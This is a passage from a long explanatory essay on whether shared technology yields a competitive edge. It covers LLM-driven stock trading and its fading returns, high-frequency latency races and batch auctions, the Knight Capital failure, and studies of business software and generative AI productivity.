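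Over the whole period, the strategy gained about 700% before costs. A cost of 0.05% for buying and selling each position reduced the gain to just over 300%, and a cost of 0.2% eliminated the profit. Market makers, who trade very cheaply, could have used the strategy, but most other investors could not.

The strategy also weakened quickly, as its yearly Sharpe ratio before costs shows.

| Period | Sharpe ratio |
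|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang explain the decline by the mechanism in the $100 share example. As more investors use capable language models, they push the opening price closer to the level the models imply, which leaves less drift to exploit. Lopez-Lira and Tang call their evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed.

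The timing supports only part of the paper's explanation. More than half of the fall in the ratio came between late 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022, and the version of GPT-4 in the study dates from March 2023. Widespread use of these tools cannot have caused most of that early fall, though the later decline fits the explanation better. The first figure also covers just three months. The highest returns in the table are hypothetical, because no fund could have used GPT-4 in 2021.

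Trading strategies based on better models performed better. Over the full period, the strategy using GPT-4 had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97, compared with 1.66 for GPT-3.5, while those using much older models such as GPT-2 lost money. If that pattern continues, each new model could give investors an edge over those still using the last one. The edge wouldn't last long, but the developer would have eager customers for every release.

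### Do funds that use AI earn more?

A simulated strategy leaves out much of what real funds face. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI after ChatGPT's launch earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for standard measures of risk. Other kinds of investment fund gained nothing. An earlier version of the paper also found no significant gain for smaller, younger and less active hedge funds. Because anyone could subscribe to ChatGPT, Sheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the AI specialists the successful funds employed.

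The researchers had to infer which funds were using AI. They checked whether ChatGPT's output matched the changes in a fund's holdings, as Goyal (2025) explained when discussing the paper at a conference. A fund whose human analysts reached the same conclusions as ChatGPT might look like an AI user, and if those analysts were good, the estimate would credit AI with their success.

The longer record of funds using earlier kinds of AI is the best guide to how long such a gain might last. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, Chen, Sialm and Xu trace AI-driven investing back to the early 2010s. AI hedge funds outperformed others in the early years, but their advantage shrank over time, even for the funds that had adopted AI first. According to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, the study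 counts a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentions AI techniques, so some of these funds may have used AI less than they advertised. Sheng and colleagues' data cover only the first years after ChatGPT, and the gain they found may fade in the same way.

### When many funds hold the same positions

Crowding occurs when many investors use the same signals and so hold the same positions. McLean and Pontiff found signs of it. Before publication, a signal's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished signals and had almost no relation to those of published ones. After publication, the pattern reversed, probably because the same funds had begun trading on all the published signals, so money flowing into or out of those funds moved the signals' returns together.

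From 7 to 9 August 2007, many funds that traded on such signals suffered some of their worst losses ever, although the stock market as a whole ended the week slightly higher. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a typical strategy to reconstruct the episode. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold its holdings in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce risk after losses elsewhere. Prices rebounded sharply on 10 August, which suggests that forced trading had moved them rather than bad news about the companies. Funds that had already sold missed much of the recovery.

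Borrowing made the losses spread. A fund with $100 million of its own money might have bought $400 million of shares and shorted another $400 million. Suppose a rival with the same positions starts to close them, so the shares the fund owns fall by 1% and those it has shorted rise by 1%. The fund would lose $8 million, or 8% of its money. If its lenders limit positions to eight times its capital, it would then have to close $64 million of them by selling the falling shares and buying back the rising ones, which would push prices further against every fund with the same positions.

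Khandani and Lo also argued that funds had borrowed more in the years before 2007 to make up for shrinking returns. In the earlier example, where a signal's return drops from 10% to 4.2%, a fund would need positions about 2.4 times as large to make the same profit, and it would then lose about 2.4 times as much on a bad day. In the race models, a smaller prize makes competitors more careful, but these funds had reason to take more risk because their clients still expected the old returns.

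The losses of August 2007 are closer to a shared hazard than baseball's injuries are. Even a fund that had borrowed little and tested its methods carefully lost money when its rivals sold the same shares. But it could have protected itself by holding different shares, whereas a competitor in the race models cannot escape a disaster.

Investors who rely on the same language model could also make the same mistake at the same time. When the insurer Cigna gave up its pursuit of Humana in December 2023, a commercial news-scoring tool rated the headline as good for Humana. GPT-4 rated it as bad, because Humana's shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid. When investors use different tools, some of their errors cancel out as they trade with one another, but if they all used the same tool, no one would trade against its errors.

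AI hedge funds do not yet show this problem. Chen, Sialm and Xu found that their returns move together less than those of other hedge funds. Many of these funds may have trained their own models on their own data, in which case the finding is weak evidence about investors who all use the same few chatbots.

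## High-frequency trading, where everyone is fast

Returns on published stock-market signals fell as more funds traded on them. Competition did not reduce profits in the same way in high-frequency trading, where firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Rivals repeatedly matched one another's speed, but arriving first remained worth about as much as before. The fastest firms now see the same prices at almost the same moment and use similar equipment, yet this near-equality has not ended the race between them.

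### How an outdated price starts a race

A share usually trades in many places at once. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) counts 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues for American shares alone. Market makers post standing offers to buy and sell on each of them. They earn the spread, the small gap between their buying price and their higher selling price. In return they supply liquidity, meaning that an investor can trade immediately without moving the price much.

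Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.00 on two exchanges. A large buyer takes the shares on the first exchange, and the price there jumps to $10.03. The offer on the second exchange is now stale, because anyone who buys there at $10.00 can sell at $10.03 and make $30. Six fast firms see this at almost the same moment. One is the market maker, which sends a message to cancel its offer, and the other five send buy orders. The second exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody makes any money. If a buy order arrives first, its sender makes the $30 and the other firms are too late.

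Traders call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay between an event and a response to it. It takes no special insight, since everyone can see that $10.00 is the wrong price. With six equally fast firms, the market maker has a one-in-six chance of cancelling in time. It widens its spread to cover the expected loss, so ordinary investors pay for the race.

Each of the other five firms also has a one-in-six chance, worth $5 on average. If one of them becomes slightly faster than the rest, it can expect to win nearly $30 every time. Once its rivals catch up, each firm is back to $5, but all have paid for new equipment. The winner makes $30 whether it arrives a second early or a microsecond (a millionth of a second) early, so decisiveness is about as high as it can be. Even if every firm used identical technology and received the news at the same instant, the exchange would still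 have to put one message first, and its sender would get the money.

### Shorter opportunities, same profit

Budish, Cramton and Shim measured one such contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, while a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price moves in one city, the price in the other has to follow, and until it does, a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity hardly changed, and the researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

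Unlike the profit from a published signal, the price gap in latency arbitrage does not shrink as more firms compete for it. The size of the gap depends on how far the price jumps in one market before anyone can react in the other. Faster firms close the gap sooner, but they do not make the jump smaller. A system that responded in 50 milliseconds could have won many of the races in 2005 but almost none in 2011, even though faster firms could still profit from the gaps.

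Firms therefore kept spending. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, describes a $300 million private cable built in 2010. It ran in a nearly straight line between Chicago and the New York area and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon beat it, because their signals travel through air faster than light travels through glass. Firms also moved their trading programs from software onto specialised chips and rented space next to the exchanges' own computers. By 2021 they were measuring their advantages in microseconds and sometimes billionths of a second.

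Budish and his co-authors consider this spending socially wasteful because it mostly determines which firm collects the profit. It is still rational for each firm to keep investing, because a firm that stopped would soon lose every race.

### Counting the losers

An exchange's public records show completed trades but not the orders that arrived too late, so for years nobody could count these races directly. Aquilina and his co-authors counted them using data that Britain's financial regulator, where O'Neill worked, obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained all 2.2 billion messages between traders and the exchange about Britain's 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. These messages included the replies telling traders that an order or cancellation had failed.

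The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not have been a reaction to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds.

For a typical company among the 100 largest, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median margin was 46. In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. For each company's shares, the races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of trading by value.

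An average race was worth only about £2, roughly half the smallest step by which the price can move. About a fifth of races lost money because the price did not move as the traders expected. But this one exchange had about 71,000 races a day. The researchers estimated that races were worth around £60 million a year in British shares and, by extrapolation, around $5 billion a year in shares worldwide. These estimates depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

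| Longest gap between messages | Share of trading value in races | Fall in the cost of liquidity if races ended | Worldwide prize in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds on average) | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The widest window includes firms whose equipment is good but not the best. The British figures come from direct observation, but the worldwide ones are based on the assumption that other countries' markets work like London's, which may well be wrong. American trading, for example, is split among far more venues. The total also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds, where similar races take place, so the amount at stake across all markets could be larger.

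Within the nine-week sample, the daily prize was larger when there was more trading, and the amount of trading alone accounted for 81% of the prize's variation. That fits the idea that price movements create the prize and competitors only divide it, but it can't confirm the idea because the set of competitors probably changed little over the period. The seven-year record from Chicago and New York is better evidence that the prize remains when everyone gets faster.

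### Why so few firms win

Any firm with enough money can rent space beside an exchange's computers, subscribe to its fastest data feed and use a microwave link. Yet in London three firms won about 55% of the races, and six firms won 82% and accounted for 87% of the losses. In shares of the 100 largest companies, the most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the runner-up won 18% and lost 27%. The leaders were so evenly matched that none could count on winning any particular race.

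Everyone is fast only by past standards. A firm with ordinary modern equipment would easily have beaten the best firms of 2005 but would be too slow to win today. The head of an American high-frequency firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" in the United States at about that time.

One likely reason is the cost of staying on top. If six firms share £60 million a year equally, each receives £10 million to spend on equipment and engineers, but if sixty share it, each receives only £1 million, which may not pay for the equipment needed to win. The number of serious competitors stops growing when another one could not cover its costs. The London data cover too short a period to show whether the same six firms stay on top from year to year or whether newcomers sometimes replace them.

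Much of the money comes from outside the top six. By value, they sent about 80% of the successful orders that took other traders' offers in races, but they had posted only 42% of the offers taken, and slower participants had posted the rest. A close race can last a long time if the racers keep profiting from people who are not competing in it.

### What investors get from fast traders

Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more liquid and prices more accurate. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* makes a similar case for continuous trading, in which an exchange handles each order as it arrives, and reports that most market observers agree. The critics accept part of the argument. Aquilina and his colleagues write that replacing human dealers with computers clearly lowered the cost of trading, and many of the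 firms that race also post offers that other investors use.

But most of that improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2005 the typical arbitrage opportunity between Chicago and New York still lasted almost a tenth of a second, so investors had received most of the benefit of automation before firms began competing over microseconds. The defence is much stronger for computerised trading in general than for the latest spending on speed, because it is hard to see who gains from a price being corrected ten microseconds sooner, apart from the firm that corrects it.

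The cost to each investor is small. In London it came to about 0.005% of the value of trades made outside races, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase. The researchers think households saving for retirement need not worry about it. A 17% cut in the cost of liquidity would matter to large investors, who trade constantly.

### Speed and careful code

The race models predict that competitors with a small lead will cut corners. Budish and his co-authors describe how this could happen in trading. Robust code checks its inputs, compares its output with what it expected and stops when something looks wrong, and each check takes time. The typical winning margin is 5 to 10 microseconds, so a check that takes 10 can turn a win into a loss, and continuous trading rewards firms for leaving it out. In a letter to the American futures regulator, they add that the design of continuous markets rests on an implicit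 assumption that computers are infinitely fast, which they call a basic source of instability.

The failure of Knight Capital in 2012 at first looks like an example of this. Knight was a large American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

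The New York Stock Exchange was to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code went into Knight's order router, a system that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter the function used to determine when an order was complete, and they did not retest the function.

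From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

When the first orders reached the eighth server, they switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold enough. While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion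 of short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

The regulator blamed poor controls and did not find that haste had caused the failure. Knight had no written procedure for installing code on the router and did not require a second person to review the work. It also had no automatic limit to stop the router once the firm as a whole had taken on too much risk. Some of these faults were years old. In October 2011, test data left running by mistake cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that problem without looking for similar ones elsewhere.

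Knight may have been under some time pressure. The SEC approved the exchange's programme on 3 July, four weeks before the launch, and Knight might have lost customers by missing the first day. But asking a colleague to check eight servers takes minutes and does not slow trading. The argument about code and speed applies better to another missing safeguard, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which could have delayed each order slightly. The SEC did not say that Knight had left it out for that reason, and the router was built to carry out customers' orders, which is a different business from latency arbitrage.

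Knight's failure therefore shows how much damage a fast automated system can do without proper checks, but it is weak evidence that competition on speed leads firms to drop them. Knight also bore most of the financial loss itself, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. The hazard was shared in a mild form, because Knight's orders changed the prices other traders got, for better or worse. In 37 companies' shares, Knight's orders made up more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%.

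The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 that required every broker with direct access to an exchange to control these risks. A common rule helps with the problem that Budish and his co-authors describe, because a firm doesn't fall behind by running a check if all its rivals have to run one too. But the rule works only if firms follow it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC 2013).

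### Making a tiny lead worthless

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges use frequent batch auctions. The exchange would divide the day into short intervals, collect the orders that arrive in each one, and match them at the end of the interval in a single auction, with all trades at the same price. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, Budish's slides on the proposal, suggests intervals of 10 or 100 milliseconds, which a person would hardly notice but which would give a computer time to do a great deal.

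In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its $10.00 offer before the auction. If it didn't, the other five firms could no longer win by arriving first. They would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to nearly $10.03 and give most of the $30 to the market maker.

A lead would still matter if the news came just before an interval closed, so that one firm's order made it into the auction and a rival's did not. The chance of this is the lead divided by the length of the interval:

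chance that a lead matters = lead ÷ interval

A lead of 10 microseconds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mattering if auctions run every 10 milliseconds, and a 1 in 10,000 chance if they run every 100 milliseconds. Even then, two firms that both make it into the auction have to compete on price. Firms would have far less reason to spend millions to gain a few microseconds, and they could let their programs run more checks.

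The spread of technology narrows the lead but doesn't shrink this prize. A batch auction shrinks the prize and makes a small lead less decisive, without changing how equal the firms are. Both effects should calm a race in the models. Such a change depends on an authority that decides what counts as first, and in trading the exchange has that power. Exchanges may be reluctant to use it, though, because they sell the fast data feeds and the space beside their computers that make small leads possible.

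Several exchanges have instead chosen a speed bump, a deliberate delay to incoming orders. If every message is delayed equally, the messages still arrive in the same order, and traders within that exchange race as before. Some versions therefore delay only the orders that take an existing offer, which gives the market maker a head start in cancelling it. Between 2015 and 2019, exchanges including the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange made various proposals. Regulators had to rule on some of them but reached no broad agreement.

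### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The best real-world test of batch auctions came in March 2020, when Taiwan's stock exchange replaced them with continuous trading. The exchange had matched orders in auctions every five seconds since 2014. According to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*, it was the only major market to use auctions throughout the day.

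*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that market makers lost more to traders who took their outdated offers, investors paid more to trade, and the number of shares on offer fell, as critics of continuous trading would expect. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from the same event. It reported that the number of shares on offer more than doubled, rising four- or fivefold for the most heavily traded companies, and that spreads narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a commercial interest in how exchanges work, which is a reason to give its analysis less weight, though not to dismiss it.

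The timing makes either result hard to interpret. Taiwan made the change during the market panic at the start of the pandemic, and its main share index fell 3.7% on the first day under the new rules. Under any system, trading after the change could look expensive compared with the calm months before the panic and cheap compared with its worst days. A study has to separate the effect of the new rules from that of the recovery, and the two analyses may differ partly because they did this in different ways.

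Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 to 500 times longer than the intervals Budish suggested. Five seconds is long enough for an investor to notice and for prices elsewhere to move several times. A 10-millisecond auction would mostly avoid these drawbacks. Even if Citadel Securities is right that investors were better off without five-second auctions, much shorter ones might still remove the reward for being a few microseconds faster.

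## Business software and generative AI in ordinary firms

An ordinary company that buys better software can serve more customers with the same staff. That gain remains when its rivals buy the software too, but the company may have to pass it on to customers as lower prices. High-frequency traders, by contrast, compete for money that price jumps create, and faster machines add little to the total.

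Carr (2003), in *IT Doesn’t Matter*, made the best-known case that companies gain no edge from technology everyone can buy. Information technology had grown from less than 5% of American companies' capital spending in 1965 to nearly half by the end of the 1990s. Executives assumed that anything so powerful and widespread must help them beat their rivals. Nicholas Carr, an editor at the *Harvard Business Review*, thought they had it backwards. A company gets ahead by having something its rivals lack, so a technology gives less of an edge the further it spreads. The magazine's next issue carried more than a dozen letters in response, according to McCredie (2003), in *Does IT Matter to Higher Education?*

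### Why shared technology stops giving an edge

Carr separates proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, which one company can keep to itself, from infrastructural ones, such as railways, which are worth far more when many companies share them. A rail line that serves one factory is worth little compared with an open network that connects every factory to every customer.

An infrastructural technology can give early users an edge while it is scarce. Around 1900, before power grids reached most factories, America's largest maker of nuts and bolts built its plant near the hydroelectric station at Niagara Falls. Other manufacturers gained an edge by using electricity better. Many factories had replaced the waterwheel with a single electric power source but kept the pulleys and gears that carried its power around the building, while a few manufacturers removed the pulleys and fitted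 motors to the machines themselves. Eventually every new factory had power outlets throughout, so manufacturers no longer had to work out the better arrangement themselves.

Carr's main example from computing is American Hospital Supply, a distributor that began letting hospitals order electronically in 1976. This let hospitals keep less stock, and for several years no other distributor offered the same service. From 1978 to 1983 the company's sales rose 13% a year and its profits 18%, well above the industry average. Personal computers, packaged software and common network standards then made electronic ordering available to everyone. By the early 1990s, the company's senior executives saw their ageing private system as a heavy burden.

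Carr expected later advantages to disappear sooner than earlier ones. Processing power that cost $480 in 1978 cost $4 in 1995, and software makers were building the best working methods into products that anyone could buy. He advised companies to spend less, let impatient rivals pay for the experiments, and worry more about breakdowns and security breaches than about missed opportunities. He thought many companies had rushed their purchases in the 1990s because they hoped for a first-mover advantage or feared being left behind, and that these hopes and fears were nearly always unfounded.

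He supported this advice with a 2002 comparison of 7,500 large American companies by the consulting firm Alinean. The 25 with the highest economic returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on information technology, while the typical company spent 3.7%. This is weak evidence that spending less improves returns, because a company with a popular product has high revenue for reasons unrelated to computers, which makes its technology budget a smaller share of that revenue.

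### A test for lasting advantage

Carr's argument resembles a test from the resource-based view of the firm, which management scholars were already using. *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (Barney, 1991) proposed that a resource can keep a firm ahead only if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace. The hospital ordering system was valuable, and for several years it was rare, but it was no longer hard to imitate or replace once a competitor could build an equivalent from standard parts.

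In *Information Technology and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, Mata, Fuerst and Barney (1995) applied the test to five possible sources of advantage: the cost to customers of switching suppliers, access to capital, proprietary technology, technical skill, and managers' skill in using technology. Only managers' skill seemed likely to give a lasting advantage. A rival can hire programmers or raise money fairly quickly, but good management of technology depends on years of small decisions and on working relationships that outsiders can't easily see or copy.

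Thirty years later Jay Barney reached much the same conclusion about AI. The University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage* reports his argument that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, is cheap and available to every firm in an industry. He argues that all of them will therefore have to adopt it and none will gain a lasting edge. Barney and Reeves expect the technology to remove more advantages than it creates. For example, a law firm known for drafting contracts quickly would lose that distinction once any competitor could draft them in minutes. They add that AI may increase the value of advantages that rivals cannot use it to copy, such as a trusted name.

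### Productivity without profit

Suppose ten delivery firms each charge $100 for a job that costs them $90. They need the remaining $10 to cover the money tied up in their vans. Route-planning software then cuts the cost of a job to $80. The first firm to install it earns $20 a job while the others still earn $10. Once all ten have it, they undercut one another until the price reaches $90, so customers get the whole saving and each firm earns $10 again. A firm that refused the software would earn nothing, because its costs would equal the new price.

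The software is worth $10 a job to a firm at both stages. At first it raises the firm's profit from $10 to $20, and later it prevents a fall from $10 to zero. Companies can therefore feel strong pressure to adopt a technology even after it has spread so widely that it gives none of them an edge.

Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity without Profit?*, looked for this pattern among 370 large firms. They found that information technology had raised productivity and created substantial value for consumers, but had not produced unusually high profits. *The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994) describes an earlier version of the tests, on 367 firms from 1988 to 1992.

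They measured productivity by estimating how a firm's output changed with its computers, other equipment and labour. An extra dollar of computers returned more than it cost, even if they assumed that owning the machines cost 34% of their value every year. They measured business performance by profits and stock-market returns, and found no clear connection between either and computer spending.

The consumer test relies on the falling price of computing. A firm willing to pay $5,000 for a machine that now costs $2,000 is $3,000 better off, and competition should push it to pass that gain on to its customers. Since the price fell by about 20% a year, researchers can use the growth in purchases to estimate roughly how much buyers would have paid for each additional machine. Adding up the differences between those amounts and the actual price gives an estimate of the total benefit. Brynjolfsson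 had earlier used this method to estimate a gain of about $50 billion across the American economy in 1987.

The evidence that computers did not raise profits is weaker than the evidence that they raised productivity. The average firm owned $110 million of computers, only about 1% of its equipment and other capital. If it had kept an extra return of 30% a year on those computers, its profit would have risen by $33 million, or 0.4% of its sales. An effect that small is easy to miss among the other things that affect profits. The survey also counted the machines but not the cost of retraining staff and reorganising work around them, so computers probably looked more productive than they were.

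### Why some firms pulled ahead anyway

Erik Brynjolfsson later argued that business software had made competition fiercer and companies less alike. He and Andrew McAfee examined all publicly traded American companies from the 1960s to 2005. Their 2008 article, reprinted by CIO as *IT investments that matter*, reports that the gap between the best and worst performers in an industry widened in the mid-1990s, when companies began using the internet and enterprise software (which runs orders, stock and accounts across a whole organisation). Sales also became more concentrated in a few firms, and firms overtook one another more often in the sales rankings. The changes were greatest in the industries that used the most technology. Mergers, globalisation and research spending had only small effects.

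This is compatible with the earlier finding about profit. Suppose four firms each earn $10 million. After they all install the same software, one earns $22 million and the others earn $10 million, $6 million and $2 million. The average is still $10 million, so a study of average profit would find no effect. But the firms now have far more reason to care which of them uses the software best.

Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues (2007) argue in *Scale without Mass* that the gap is widening because a working method spreads easily inside a company but is hard for a rival to copy. In 2002 the American pharmacy chain CVS found that 17% of its prescriptions had problems during the computerized insurance check. Most had simple causes, such as a wrong date of birth, but the customer had left the shop before the check took place. CVS moved the check to when the customer handed in the prescription and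 built the new procedure into its software. Within a year, more than 4,000 pharmacies were using it.

Their example of failed copying is Kmart, a discount chain that tried to adopt many of the methods of its more efficient rival, Walmart. Kmart announced a $1.7 billion overhaul of its technology and buildings in October 2000, wrote off $130 million of the investment a year later, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that at least 80% of the cost of an enterprise software project goes on training and on procedures specific to the firm. Buying the same program therefore gives a rival only a small part of what makes it work.

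Carr, by contrast, thought that companies that bought a standard program also bought a standard way of working. The cases don't settle the disagreement. The CVS case shows that a good idea can spread quickly inside a large company, but not that the company can keep it from others for long, because any pharmacist could understand and copy what CVS did. Kmart had been through four heads of technology in five years and might have failed at any large project.

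Other studies support the claim that firms differ in how well they use technology. Aral and Weill found that some firms get more value than others in the same industry from each dollar they spend on it. Chun, Kim and Morck found that companies newly successful with information technology unpredictably undermined established ones. Both findings are consistent with the "managerial skill" that passed Barney's test.

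If McAfee and Brynjolfsson are right, enterprise software increased the prize and also made it harder to stay in front. "Winners can win big and fast, but not necessarily for very long," they wrote. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the prize, so a smaller lead and a larger prize both reduce safety. Most of these firms shared no hazard that could ruin them all, so the result was mainly that managers' jobs got harder, but software that anyone could buy did not make competition less intense.

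### When AI helps weaker workers most

Whether generative AI follows Carr's pattern or McAfee and Brynjolfsson's depends partly on which workers it helps most. Firms should become more alike if it mostly helps weaker workers, and the gaps between firms should widen if it mostly helps those who were already good.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled hardly changed. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so it seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to the rest. This happened within one company,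 but if a supplier trained one assistant on conversations from several competitors, the firm with the best agents could lose part of its advantage.

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar levelling effect in writing. They gave 453 professionals short tasks such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. The users took 40% less time, graders rated their work 18% higher, and the gap between good and poor writers narrowed.

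*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite result for running a business. The study followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Some received an ordinary business guide, while others could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions over WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average. In a revised version of the paper, owners who had been doing well before the trial improved their results by just over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. One possible reason, based on the messages, is that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

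A support agent can send an AI-suggested reply almost unchanged and soon see whether it worked. A shopkeeper who asks AI how to increase sales has to choose from several plausible suggestions, pay to try one, and wait for the result. Owners without good judgement may spend scarce money on bad ideas that a better judge could discard.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants, supports this explanation. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, consultants who had scored below average improved more than those who had scored above it. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so the boundary between these two kinds of task has moved since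 2023.

All these trials are better evidence about individuals than about firms. If an AI assistant makes a company's weakest employees nearly as good as its best, it helps the company catch up with a rival that hires better staff. But the company may still be worse than the rival at deciding which work to give the assistant, and the Kenyan results suggest that these decisions could come to matter more.

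### Similar tools, similar ideas

A shared tool can also make competitors' products more alike. Barney says that if different companies ask a chatbot for seven new toothbrush ideas, their lists will be much the same. His example is only an illustration, but researchers have tested the general claim.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative and better written, with the largest improvement among less creative writers. But the assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones did.

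In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) describe a task where people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

This is worse for a company than losing a lead. If three toothbrush makers launch the same model in the same spring, they have to compete on price, and each may earn less than it would have from a slightly worse idea of its own. But companies can avoid the problem more easily than the experiments imply. Participants mostly gave one chatbot the same short task with no private information. A manufacturer can give the chatbot customer complaints and test results that its rivals don't have, and should get different suggestions.

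### Many adopters, few reported profits

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary enormously. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares three of them.

| Source | What counts as adoption | Share of businesses or respondents |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, to 3 May 2026 | A US business used AI in the previous two weeks | 19.8% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A US business in Ramp's payments data bought an AI product that month | 55.9% |
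| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | A respondent's organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to American business as a whole, because it comes from a representative survey that includes small firms. By contrast, more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. None of the three figures measures how much work AI does. McKinsey's survey counts an organisation as an adopter whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or has one department that drafts advertisements with a chatbot.

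Profits have been slower to appear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of respondents said AI had increased their organisation's operating profit at all, close to the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported from McKinsey's survey the year before. Yet eight in ten respondents to the 2026 survey said AI had made them personally more productive.

This looks like Hitt and Brynjolfsson's result from thirty years earlier, but competition may not be the cause. Prices fall only after many rivals have adopted a technology, and in 2025 nearly two-thirds of respondents said their organisations had not begun to use AI across the enterprise. The time staff save may also be too scattered to reduce costs. Ten minutes a day for each of a thousand employees adds up to about 20 full-time jobs, but the company saves no wages unless it reorganises the work or sells more.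 Staff may also overestimate how much faster AI makes them.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If companies have yet to reorganise, profits should rise as they do so. If competition is passing the gain to customers, profits will stay flat and prices should fall in the industries that use AI most. A survey of managers about their own profits can't distinguish between the two. It also misses the damage to companies that lose business to a rival's AI, since their managers are unlikely to report this as an effect of their own AI use.

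A small group reports large gains. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) notes that about 6% of respondents in the 2025 survey credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit. If those figures are right, the best adopters may be pulling ahead of other firms, much as they did with enterprise software. But managers of a successful company may be too quick to credit a fashionable investment with its success.

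The evidence of widening gaps between firms is firmer for earlier kinds of AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used job advertisements and employees' CVs to measure how many AI specialists American firms hired in the 2010s. Firms that invested more in AI grew faster, largely by creating new products, and the growth was concentrated among firms that were already large. Industries that invested more also became more concentrated.

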